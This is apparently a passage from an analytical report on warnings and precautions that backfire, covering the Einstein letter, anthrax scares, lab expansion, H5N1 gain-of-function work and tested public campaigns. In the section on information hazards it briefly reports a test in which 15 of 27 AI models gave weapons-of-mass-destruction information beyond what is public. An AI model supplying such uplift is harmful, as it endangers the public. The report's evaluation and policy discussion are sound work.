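The Department of Energy's historians think that British officials' discussions of the MAUD report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to the Allied work on a bomb. The report that persuaded Bush to build a bomb therefore seems to have alerted a second rival, the Soviet Union. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, later passed on details of the American design. The Soviet programme grew towards the end of the war, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

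Bush's ban on publication could keep experimental results from foreign scientists, but they could still see that Americans had stopped publishing. In 1939 physicists everywhere were excited about fission. Anyone abroad who looked for the next American papers and found none could guess that the government now thought the work important. The ban could therefore draw attention to the research, as Thatcher's ban did to *Spycatcher*.

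The Soviet Union might have built a bomb anyway, since its physicists knew about fission. But the American project made its task easier and more urgent, and after August 1945 everyone knew that a bomb could work. The physicists who warned Roosevelt had thought about a race with Germany. At Los Alamos, Bohr told Rotblat that he expected a second race to follow, between East and West.

### Removing one link at a time

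Historians and political scientists use process tracing to study the causes of a one-time event. They divide the proposed chain of causes into links and ask what evidence each should have left. Political scientists call some of these checks hoop tests, meaning that a claim must pass them or be rejected. For example, the letter could have led to the Uranium Committee only if Roosevelt learned of it first. He did, but this is weak evidence, since he could have had other reasons for setting up the committee. A "smoking gun" is evidence that strongly confirms a claim, such as a note in which a decision-maker gives his reason. After checking the links, the investigator asks what would have happened without each one.

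Many popular accounts treat the letter as decisive. The Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) credits it with changing the course of history by bringing the government into nuclear research. An essay on the history website Not Even Past calls it a "master plan" for the Manhattan Project. "Master plan" goes too far, since Einstein had asked for a go-between, some ore and a little money. The Nuclear Museum's claim is easier to defend, because Roosevelt set up the committee within days of Sachs's visits.

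Wellerstein doubts that even this mattered much. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from someone else, so he might have set up a similar committee without the letter. The committee produced reports, but by early 1941 it had failed to convince the officials who ran American science that a bomb was worth building. Wellerstein thinks that if nothing further had happened, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

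The other links support him, because removing the MAUD report changes the outcome much more than removing the letter. If Einstein had never signed the letter, Frisch and Peierls would still have done their calculations in Britain, and the MAUD report would still have reached Bush, who owed his position to his own lobbying and the fall of France. If the letter had arrived but the MAUD report had not, Bush would have had only two reports from the Academy in July 1941, which gave him no reason to expect a bomb in time for the war.

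The best argument that the letter made a difference concerns plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. The MAUD Committee had dismissed plutonium and recommended only uranium-235. The Americans pursued both, partly because Fermi and Szilárd were already trying, with the help of the $6,000, to build the kind of pile that could produce plutonium. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki used plutonium. But Fermi and Szilárd had begun their experiments before the government paid for anything, and scientists in California discovered plutonium independently of the letter. The letter may have saved the plutonium programme some months, but it is hard to argue that it saved more.

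The fear of a German bomb would have existed without the letter. Karl Compton used the German threat to hurry Bush, and Arthur Compton used the danger of an enemy bomb to argue for more money. Bush and Roosevelt knew that scientists had discovered fission in Berlin and that a large part of a research institute there was working on uranium. Without this fear, it is difficult to see why a country at war would have spent so much on factories for untested processes. Japan's attack gave America another enemy, but, as the CERN Courier points out, it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. The argument that Germany might build a bomb first probably brought the first atomic bomb forward by several years, even if the letter made little difference.

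Even without the fear of Germany, somebody would eventually have built an atomic bomb. The physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote after the war, in a passage Wellerstein quotes, that Americans would have discovered fission within weeks if the Germans had kept their discovery secret. But the first bomb might not have come until the late 1940s or the 1950s. Hiroshima would not have been bombed with it in 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union might have developed the bomb at the same time, without having seen what it could do to a city. The world could have been safer or more dangerous as a result.

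Whether the warning backfired depends on which risk is meant. The physicists wanted to reduce the chance that Hitler alone would have an atomic bomb, and an Allied programme was a sensible precaution given what they knew in 1939. The precaution turned out to be unnecessary, because Germany failed for other reasons. But the fear of a German bomb probably increased the risk of nuclear war in general for at least some years, because it led the Allies to build the weapons and helped to start the Soviet programme.

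### Einstein's regret

Einstein later wished that he had not signed the letter. He wrote that if he had known "that the Germans would not succeed", he "never would have moved a finger". CounterPunch's *Einstein’s Atomic Regrets* (2019) gives his 1950 book *Out of My Later Years* as the source. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes the remark in slightly different words. He also called the letter "the greatest mistake" of his life, according to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997).

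In the first remark, Einstein regretted only that he had acted on a belief about Germany that turned out to be wrong, which is a narrower regret than people often take it to be. He could not have known in August 1939 that the belief was wrong. He also seems to have accepted more of the blame than the evidence supports. He had no part in the later work, and Bush decided against consulting him in 1941, partly because officials considered him politically unreliable.

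The American government had encouraged people to exaggerate Einstein's role. Wellerstein found that officials put the letter into many early copies of the Smyth Report, the official account of the project released after the bombing of Japan. Einstein was the most famous scientist in the world and a well-known pacifist, so other people would find it harder to object to the bomb if even he had thought it necessary.

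## Warnings about biological weapons

Unlike the physicists who wrote privately to warn Roosevelt in 1939, American officials in the 1990s warned about germ weapons on television, which may have given terrorists the idea of using them. Fear of such weapons also led the government to fund more laboratories from which someone could steal a pathogen, and fear of new pandemics helped to justify experiments that made viruses more dangerous.

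### The memo from Kabul

In November 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, bought two used computers in Kabul. According to ArtsJournal (2004), someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell. One held a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atef, the group's military chief.

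Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying that people could make them simply from easily available materials. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, gives a longer extract, in which he says the weapons are as destructive as nuclear ones and suggests hiring a specialist.

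The English text is a translation, and accounts differ on whether the computers came from Atef's office or al-Zawahiri's. But American forces later found letters near Kandahar from a scientist who was reporting to al-Zawahiri on the same project, so there is little reason to doubt the memo.

Milton Leitenberg, an American arms-control researcher, thinks the "enemy" was probably William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of this was allegedly found in Afghanistan. In *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg (2009) argues that alarmist American talk provoked al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain biological weapons. If terrorists ever succeed with such a weapon, he would largely blame "incessant scaremongering".

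The memo is unusually good evidence that a warning gave someone an idea, because al-Zawahiri wrote it at the time, to a colleague, and had no reason to flatter or embarrass Americans. However, his claim cannot be true of al-Qaeda as a whole. Pita and Gunaratna report that the group had a committee for weapons of mass destruction by the early 1990s, and that bin Laden called getting such weapons a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The New York Review of Books quotes what a former member said at the trial for the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in Africa about chemical weapons allegedly made in Sudan.

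Al-Qaeda would have known about the attack in Tokyo even without Cohen. The American warnings probably drew al-Zawahiri's attention to germs in particular and persuaded him that they would be cheap.

### What al-Qaeda did next

The project began in May 1999 under the code name al-Zabadi, Arabic for yoghurt or curdled milk, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who went to Europe to look for a dangerous strain of anthrax. Rauf failed to get one and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. Sufaat worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American invasion in 2001 forced him to leave, and Malaysian police arrested him that December.

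Leitenberg calls al-Qaeda's work extremely incompetent and says the group never obtained a harmful strain. However, an American commission on intelligence concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than analysts had believed. The commission relied on classified reports, some of which it doubted. Deccan Herald describes an account in which al-Qaeda obtained a laboratory and deadly strains. Nobody has published evidence that al-Qaeda ever had a usable weapon.

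The warnings had overstated how easy biological weapons would be to make and use. Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists, yet its attack on the subway killed 13 people and its attempts to use anthrax killed nobody. The journalist Peter Bergen, who reviews this record in CTC Sentinel (2026), points out that a man with guns and no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. If al-Zawahiri believed that biological weapons were easy to make, this may help explain why he budgeted so little for them. An exaggerated warning can attract terrorists to a weapon and mislead them about what it takes to make it.

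Leitenberg traces much of the exaggeration to people confusing vulnerability assessments with threat assessments. A vulnerability assessment estimates how badly an attack could hurt a city, while a threat assessment examines whether anyone is trying to carry one out and is able to. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using a computer model that relied heavily on experts' guesses about how likely terrorists were to use each one. Leitenberg considered this a vulnerability assessment, since hardly any terrorist groups were known to be working on such weapons. Publishing a vulnerability assessment also creates what Bostrom called an attention hazard, by showing attackers what would work best.

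### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax to news organisations in New York and Florida and to two senators in Washington. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters carried the date of the 11 September attacks and slogans such as "Death to America". They seemed to confirm that terrorists now had the weapon Cohen had described.

The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax came from the army's main biodefence laboratory, in Maryland. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) names Bruce Ivins, a scientist there who worked on anthrax vaccines, as the only culprit. By 2007 genetic tests had led investigators to a flask of spores that Ivins had created and maintained. Just before each mailing, he had worked alone late at night in the laboratory that housed the flask, something he hadn't done before and could not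 explain. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to ask a grand jury to indict him.

The Department thought Ivins had acted partly to save his life's work. Cohen had announced in December 1997 that all American troops would be vaccinated against anthrax, but by the summer of 2001 new batches of the vaccine were failing potency tests, critics blamed it for illnesses among veterans of the 1991 Gulf War, and managers were considering moving Ivins to another disease. One manager recalled him answering, "I am an anthrax researcher! This is what I do." Regulators approved the vaccine within months of the letters, and Ivins later received an award for his work.

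If this account is right, Ivins committed murder to make the country take the risk of anthrax seriously, and he succeeded. But investigators inferred this motive from his emails, statements and circumstances, and they also put weight on his severe mental illness. The Washington Times (2008) remarked that nobody will ever know the motive for sure.

Some people doubt that Ivins was guilty. The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review its methods. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the Council's committee agreed that the FBI had identified the right strain of anthrax, but found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The data gave leads but did not exclude other sources (The Washington Times, 2011). The Justice Department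 had written that investigators "conclusively determined" that the flask was the source.

The committee reviewed only the science, so its finding does not affect the evidence about Ivins's working hours or behaviour. But that evidence is circumstantial, and no court heard it. Ivins's lawyer said there was no evidence that he had done anything, and Rush Holt, who represented the part of New Jersey where the letters were posted, doubted that the case would stand up in court (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*).

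Even if Ivins was not the culprit, few people could have made such pure powder. Leitenberg thinks the letters are weak evidence of what terrorists can do, because their sender was almost certainly a trained American scientist with access to dangerous strains and good equipment. Scientists have such access because governments want defences against biological weapons. The Justice Department counted 131 people with access to the high-security rooms in the building where Ivins kept the flask, and 246 in another building to which he sometimes sent samples, though some people may be on both lists.

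The letters also influenced foreign policy. Bergen thinks they shaped President Bush's view of the danger after 11 September, and that fear of terrorists with such weapons helped lead the United States to war in Iraq in 2003. Saddam Hussein had no such weapons to give to al-Qaeda. After the invasion, however, some of his former officials joined forces with al-Qaeda's new branch in Iraq, which exploded crude chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The deaths were apparently caused by the blasts rather than the chlorine. Bergen says the war produced the alliance it was supposed to prevent. This is a clear case of backfire, although the administration had other reasons for the war, and some of its members had pressed for action against Iraq before anyone opened an anthrax letter.

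### More laboratories

Leitenberg calculated that between the anthrax letters of 2001 and about 2009, the US government set aside $64 billion for defence against biological weapons, and that it was by then adding about $7 billion a year. Some of this money paid for building laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to count high-containment laboratories. In 2007 it reported that the number at biosafety level 4, the highest, had grown from five before the 2001 attacks to 15, including some that were still planned. Its 2009 report *High-Containment Laboratories* found that the number of level 3 laboratories registered to work with the most closely regulated pathogens had risen from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. Some of the added laboratories may have existed in 2004 and registered later. Laboratories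 that did not work with these pathogens did not have to register, so nobody knew the full number.

The GAO judged that every laboratory carries some risk of an accidental or deliberate release, and that the overall risk therefore rises with the number of laboratories. No federal agency was responsible for assessing the combined risk or determining how many laboratories the country needed. When the GAO revisited the subject in 2013, there was still no national assessment of that need.

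American laboratories have had accidents with dangerous pathogens, though none of the three described here killed anyone. A worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in 2006, and the university broke the law by not reporting it to the government. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax. In 2015 the army discovered that one of its sites in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade in samples that were supposed to be dead. The samples had reached nearly 200 laboratories.

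Defenders of the expansion can point to what the laboratories have done. In the last three months of 2001, a national network of laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples for anthrax, which was possible only because the network already existed. High-containment laboratories tested drugs and vaccines against COVID-19 in 2020. The United States also helped pay for a safer smallpox vaccine in case terrorists used smallpox. No such attack has happened, but doctors used the vaccine against mpox, a related disease, when it spread around the world in 2022.

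The benefits of vaccines and testing are easier to see than a small yearly chance of a catastrophe, so a good record so far cannot show that the expansion was worth the risk. The GAO complained that nobody in the government had tried to compare the benefits with the risk. Such a comparison could have led to fewer laboratories, or to the same number with better supervision.

### Bird flu in ferrets

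In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects.

The scientists wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic, because some experts believed it could not. Their experiments suggested that it could. Anthony Fauci, Gary Nabel and Francis Collins, who then held senior posts at the NIH, defended such work in the Washington Post in December 2011. They argued that knowing how a virus might become more dangerous helps researchers watch for such changes and prepare drugs and vaccines.

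That month a government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Flu researchers then agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. But there was no system for giving the missing details only to health officials who needed them, and a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing both, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers came out that year, after newspapers around the world had spent months discussing how dangerous they were.

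The experiments seem to have been somewhat useful. In 2014 scientists from several laboratories that advise the World Health Organization on flu vaccines wrote that such findings had helped them choose which natural H5N1 strains to prepare vaccines against. Critics replied that a mutation can have different effects in different strains, so a list of dangerous mutations is a poor guide to what a new virus will do. They also doubted that countries with outbreaks collected and analysed samples quickly enough for the list to help.

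The two sides disagreed much more about the danger. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University used the general record of infections in high-containment laboratories. In 2014 they estimated that a laboratory doing this work had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the number of deaths a flu pandemic could cause, which gave between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year of work. Fouchier objected that his laboratory was much safer than average, with vaccinated staff and several other precautions. After accounting for each precaution, he estimated that an accident would happen once in tens of billions of years.

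Fouchier's figure is hard to believe, since the universe is only about 14 billion years old. He multiplied the chances that separate precautions would fail, which makes sense only if one mistake cannot defeat several at once. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure may be too high for a laboratory as careful as his, and the top of their range is 700 times the bottom. Neither side could give a comparable estimate of the deaths that the research would prevent.

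In October 2014, after the CDC's anthrax accident and another in which it sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, the US government stopped funding new experiments likely to make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous in this way. It allowed funding again in December 2017 but required a special review of such projects.

### The virus hunters

In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme to look for unknown viruses in wild animals in up to 12 countries. USAID expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 viruses and planned to pick out those most likely to threaten people.

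Most new human diseases come from animals, and supporters hoped that a head start on a virus would let scientists develop tests and vaccines sooner. They could point to an earlier USAID programme, PREDICT, which had trained thousands of people and equipped laboratories in poorer countries. Although PREDICT did not forecast the COVID-19 pandemic, it helped a Thai team identify the first known case outside China in January 2020.

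One objection was that collectors could catch a virus in a remote cave and carry it to a city. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more worried about the programme succeeding. It would publish the genetic sequences of the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic, and thousands of people have the skills to make a virus from its sequence. He therefore thought a list meant for vaccine makers would be just as useful to a murderer.

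Esvelt's objection applies more to ranking viruses than to collecting them. Three virologists, Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen, had argued in *Nature* in 2018 that nobody could predict which animal virus would cause the next pandemic, and that the money should be spent on monitoring people who live or work close to animals for infections. If they were right, the ranked list would have been little use to vaccine makers, and probably less use to a murderer than Esvelt feared. Their approach would keep most of what had worked in Thailand without needing a list.

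White House officials had also raised concerns about DEEP VZN. David Willman reported in *The BMJ* in September 2023 that USAID had quietly told Congress it was ending the programme, years ahead of schedule.

By then the origin of COVID-19 had made the subject more bitter. Bergen says it is unsettled whether the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or came from animals at a market. American agencies had paid for some of the Wuhan institute's work on bat viruses, with the stated aim of preventing pandemics. Nobody has shown that research of that kind caused the outbreak, but if it did, this would be by far the worst known case of a remedy causing the disaster it was meant to prevent.

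In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate supervision. Such research makes a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. The order also suspended this work in the United States until the White House wrote a new policy, and it gave officials 120 days to replace rules the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. The deadline passed that September without a new policy. By then the NIH had halted dozens of studies, some on tuberculosis, and scientists complained that they could not tell which experiments the order covered.

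The government also closed USAID in July 2025, which ended much of the disease surveillance the agency supported abroad. Critics of virus hunting had mostly wanted to move money from it to surveillance, but the government cut both.

### Deciding what to say

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), by Gregory Lewis and four colleagues at Oxford and Johns Hopkins, advises biosecurity specialists on when to withhold information. One of its examples is the H5N1 dispute, in which the work was finished and many people already knew the results by the time the advisory board saw the papers. Lewis and colleagues therefore want researchers to consider, before they start, what they might discover. They also weigh how much a piece of information would help people with good intentions against how much it would help people with bad ones. A detail that vaccine makers already know but that would save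 a terrorist months is a poor candidate for publication. If information is worth sharing, they recommend releasing it in the way that most favours defenders, for instance after a treatment is ready.

Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013, Californian researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it. Other laboratories could not easily check this, and government scientists later found that an existing antitoxin worked. *Bioinfohazards* (2019), a guide that Megan Crawford, Finan Adamson and Jeffrey Ladish posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the harms of secrecy as well as those of openness. Researchers who do not explain the risks they are worried about find it harder to raise money and recruit people, and they may repeat one another's work or miss one another's mistakes.

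Warnings to politicians can often leave out details that would help an attacker. In 2018 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Clade X, an exercise in which former officials responded to an outbreak of an invented virus. The players could discuss hospitals, borders and vaccines without naming a real pathogen that would do the same damage. Cohen could have asked for better defences without holding up the bag of sugar, though fewer people would have remembered his warning.

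The same choice has come up with AI. Bergen reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned in June 2026 that some AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. He takes this warning more seriously than the alarms of 2001 because it comes from the industry rather than politicians. That is a weak reason, since the companies also gain when people think their products are powerful. He has better evidence from the charity Tech Against Terrorism, which found that 15 of the 27 AI models it tested gave information about weapons of mass destruction beyond what was publicly available. Legislators need to know this, but a would-be attacker also learns from it that a chatbot may be worth trying. By the test Lewis and colleagues propose, the overall result is worth publishing, but the questions that worked and the names of the most helpful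 models should go to the developers first.

A writer who is unsure whether to publish a warning can ask colleagues first. This guards against what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which many people hold the same information and the least cautious of them decides for everyone whether to release it.

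## Campaigns tested for backfire

Any estimate of the effects of Einstein's 1939 letter or William Cohen's bag of sugar in the 1990s depends on a guess about what would have happened without them. Researchers can often estimate the effects of public campaigns more reliably, because they can compare people who received a message with similar people who did not. They have done this for several efforts to prevent crime, drug use, disease and other harms. Some seem to have made things worse. Others did not, although many people had expected them to.

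### Prison visits for teenagers

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began telling visiting teenagers what prison was like, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. They hoped to frighten the teenagers out of crime. *Scared Straight*, a 1979 television documentary about the programme, claimed that 16 of 17 visitors had stayed out of trouble for the next three months. More than 30 other places copied the idea, which was very cheap. One programme in Maryland cost less than a dollar per teenager.

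The documentary had no comparison group. The criminologist James Finckenauer used one in a trial of the New Jersey programme that he published in 1982. Over six months, 41 per cent of the teenagers who attended committed new offences, compared with 11 per cent of those who did not. Since 89 per cent of the second group stayed out of trouble for six months without a visit, the documentary's success rate of 94 per cent over three months may mean only that most teenagers do not get into trouble in any three-month period.

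Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, reviewed nine trials of prison visits, with 946 young people in eight American states. In eight of the trials, researchers chose at random who would visit a prison and who would not. In the ninth they alternated between case files. Six of the trials had these results:

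| Trial | What counted as reoffending | Visited a prison | Did not visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | New offence or broken probation within 6 months | 43% | 17% |
| Illinois, 1979 | Contact with police within 5 to 15 months | 17% | 12% |
| Virginia, 1981 | New court case within 6 months | 41% | 39% |
| Texas, 1981 | New offence within 6 months | 36% | 28% |
| New Jersey, 1982 | New offence within 6 months | 41% | 11% |
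| California, 1983 | Arrest within 12 months | 81% | 67% |

Petrosino and colleagues combined these six with another Michigan trial, which had found hardly any difference, and got an odds ratio of 1.72. The odds of reoffending are the number of people who reoffend divided by the number who do not. In the six comparison groups, an average of 29 teenagers in 100 reoffended, so the odds were 29 to 71, or 0.41. Multiplying this by 1.72 gives odds of 0.70, or 41 reoffenders in 100. On this estimate, taking 100 such teenagers to a prison creates 12 more reoffenders than leaving them at home. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.13 to 2.62, so the number of reoffenders among the 100 taken to a prison could plausibly be from 32 to 52.

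The New Jersey trial found the largest harm but was also the most flawed, because several of the agencies that referred teenagers to it ignored the random assignments. Excluding that trial lowers the odds ratio to 1.47, with an interval from 1.03 to 2.11, so the harm is only just distinguishable from chance. The trials are also old, and Arnold Shapiro, who made the documentary, has objected that the programmes are very different now. Petrosino and colleagues found no sign that results had improved between 1967 and 1983, but seven trials are too few to be sure.

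Nobody knows why the visits did harm, because none of the trials tested an explanation. Petrosino and colleagues had suspected that the harshness of the prisoners' talks was the cause, but one of the worst results came from the 1967 Michigan trial, in which the teenagers only toured a reformatory and heard no talk.

In a newer review, *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency*, van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues (2021) combined 13 studies of 1,536 young people and found no significant overall effect. They included studies without random assignment and programmes in which former prisoners visited schools. They also averaged reoffending together with other outcomes, such as attitudes to crime, which the programmes did improve. Such an average can hide harm. In California, the teenagers who visited the prison did better than the others on all eight measures of attitude,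 but more of them were arrested. The review is a reason to doubt that every such programme does harm, but it is weak evidence against the finding that prison visits increase crime.

Participants could not tell that the programmes were failing. In Illinois, the teenagers, their parents and their teachers all supported the visits, and the prisoners were enthusiastic too. After the California trial, officials ended the evaluation and kept the programme.

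### Advertisements against marijuana

The US government began its National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign in 1998. Its advertisements ran nationwide, on television and elsewhere, so researchers could not keep a random group of teenagers from seeing them. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) instead compared young people who had seen many of the advertisements with others who had seen fewer. Interviewers visited a national sample at home up to four times between September 1999 and June 2004, speaking to 8,117 young people in the first round and 5,126 in the fourth.

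Most of the analyses found no effect. In one round, however, young people who had seen more advertisements were later slightly less determined to avoid marijuana. The association was −0.07 (confidence interval −0.13 to −0.01), on a scale where 0 means no association and −1 a perfect negative one. The Government Accountability Office also reviewed the evaluation. Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes its finding of no significant overall effect on whether young people started using marijuana. But those who saw more advertisements were more likely to start in one round of the survey, and the same was true over the whole campaign for girls and for children aged about 13.

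The evaluators thought the advertisements might have made drug use look common. Their official report, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, suggests that "perceptions of other kids' use of marijuana" may link the advertisements to the harm. For example, a 13-year-old girl who has never been offered marijuana sees repeated advertisements about how to refuse it. She may conclude from the government's effort that most people her age use it. That impression may be new to her, even though she has already heard that marijuana is bad.

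The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that the campaign did any harm is much weaker than the evidence against prison visits. Young people who remember many anti-drug advertisements may watch more television, or may notice the advertisements because they are already curious about drugs. The evaluators interviewed the same people repeatedly, so they could check that people saw the advertisements before they used marijuana, but curiosity could have come before both. They also tested many outcomes in many groups, and a few tests would probably show harm by chance.

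Other studies of the campaign found benefits. Among teenagers with a strong taste for thrills, marijuana use had been rising with age, but it fell after the campaign introduced dramatic advertisements about the drug's consequences. The campaign later took the name "Above the Influence" and changed its theme to independence and personal ambition. Michael Slater and colleagues found that teenagers who saw more of these advertisements were less likely to take up marijuana. In an extract on Drug Policy Facts, they acknowledge that their study and the one by Hornik and colleagues both rely on what teenagers say about themselves, and that neither assigned anyone at random. *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 2,993 adolescents in which those who liked the campaign's advertisements later used less cannabis, but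 only if they had already been using it.

### The months before a trade ban

The strictest measure under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) is a ban on international commercial trade in a species. A government must usually propose a ban at least 150 days before the meeting that votes on it, and the ban takes effect 90 days after the meeting. Traders therefore have about eight months to buy and sell as much as possible.

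Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues (2007), in *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?*, examined trade records for species that CITES moved from its restricted list to its banned list. They found that legal trade rose sharply around the change. According to a press summary reproduced by The Student Zone (2007), they also thought the ban might then drive the trade underground. They recommended managing trade earlier and more flexibly instead of imposing last-minute bans.

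The proposals may not have caused the rise in trade. Governments propose bans for species that traders are already after, so trade might have risen anyway. The records also leave out most smuggling. But traders had an obvious reason to hurry, and they could learn the timing from the published proposals.

A rush before a ban is a harmful side effect, but whether the ban backfires depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traders normally take 1,000 tortoises a year from the wild. They take 2,000 in the year after a ban is proposed, and smugglers take 500 a year once it is in force. The ban then spares 500 tortoises a year, so it makes up for the rush in two years. But if the extra 1,000 tortoises were most of the breeding adults, the species may not last that long.

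Over longer periods, CITES seems to help many species. In countries that enforce it thoroughly, populations are about 66 per cent larger after more than 20 years of protection, and trade restrictions have worked as well as complete bans. Emory University (2022) described an analysis in which bans tended to help mammals, but reptiles tended to become more endangered after them. Two species of North African gazelle were endangered when a ban began in 2007 and have since moved to the less serious category of "vulnerable". A third, the Dorcas gazelle, had no ban and stayed "vulnerable" throughout, but it is a poor comparison because it was less endangered than the other two at the start.

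Conrad (2012), in *Trade bans*, tried to explain why some bans increase illegal trade. The danger is greatest when smugglers already have experience with the species and buyers will pay almost any price, so that the scarcity created by a ban raises prices and brings large profits.

### Asking students about suicide

Many parents and teachers worry that asking teenagers about suicide could prompt suicidal thoughts. Madelyn Gould and colleagues tested this in 2005 with 2,342 students at six schools in the suburbs of New York. *When Self-Reliance Is Not Safe*, a later paper that uses data from the same project, describes the design. The researchers randomly assigned half of the classrooms to a survey that included questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and the other half to one without them. Two days later, all the students took a second survey that included questions about suicide.

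The students who had already answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than the others, according to a summary in *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents*. The questions also did not make students worse if they were depressed, used drugs or had attempted suicide before, and some of these students seemed less distressed or suicidal because they had been asked.

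The trial was large and randomized, but it followed participants for only two days, and suicide is too rare for a trial of this size to detect a change in its rate. The result also applies only to asking about suicide, and not to other kinds of message, such as news reports that describe a celebrity's suicide in detail. Suicides often rise after those reports.

### The vaccine against HPV

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and causes most cervical cancer. When governments began vaccinating girls against it, critics feared that the girls would feel protected and start having sex earlier or with more people. This fear comes from risk compensation, a theory that began with research on road safety. According to this theory, people are comfortable with a certain level of risk and take more chances when something makes them safer. The worry that legislators will relax about AI once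 they hear somebody is working on its safety is similar.

*Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes on community rates*, a Cochrane review published in November 2025, concluded from moderate-certainty evidence that vaccination probably does not increase sexual activity. Since people may not answer questions about sex honestly, the reviewers used rates of sexually transmitted infections as a measure. The conclusion depends on agreement among many studies, because some are too imprecise to be informative alone. In one, with 493 vaccinated and 905 unvaccinated girls, the rate of chlamydia among the vaccinated was 0.68 times the rate among the unvaccinated, but the confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 7.71, so the study could not rule out either a very large fall or a sevenfold rise.

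Comparisons are difficult mainly because girls who get the HPV vaccine differ from those who do not. In the Netherlands, *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* followed 2,989 girls aged 16 and 17. The vaccinated girls were somewhat more likely to be sexually active, and the difference grew over two years, which is consistent with risk compensation. But they were also more likely to drink alcohol and to live in cities, which the vaccine would not explain, and they had had slightly fewer sexual partners. Perhaps girls who expected to have sex soon were more interested in the vaccine. In the United States, Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues (2019), in *HPV vaccination has not increased sexual activity or accelerated sexual debut*, studied college-aged men as well as women and found no increase in either group.

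The theory also depends on girls believing that the vaccine protects them against sexually transmitted infections in general, as *Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Vaccination and Adolescent Girls' Knowledge and Sexuality*, a study from western Uganda, points out. That assumption is doubtful, and the belief would matter only if fear of infection had been holding them back. A teenager's reasons for waiting may have more to do with her parents, her religion or not having met anyone she likes.

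### Solar geoengineering and cutting emissions

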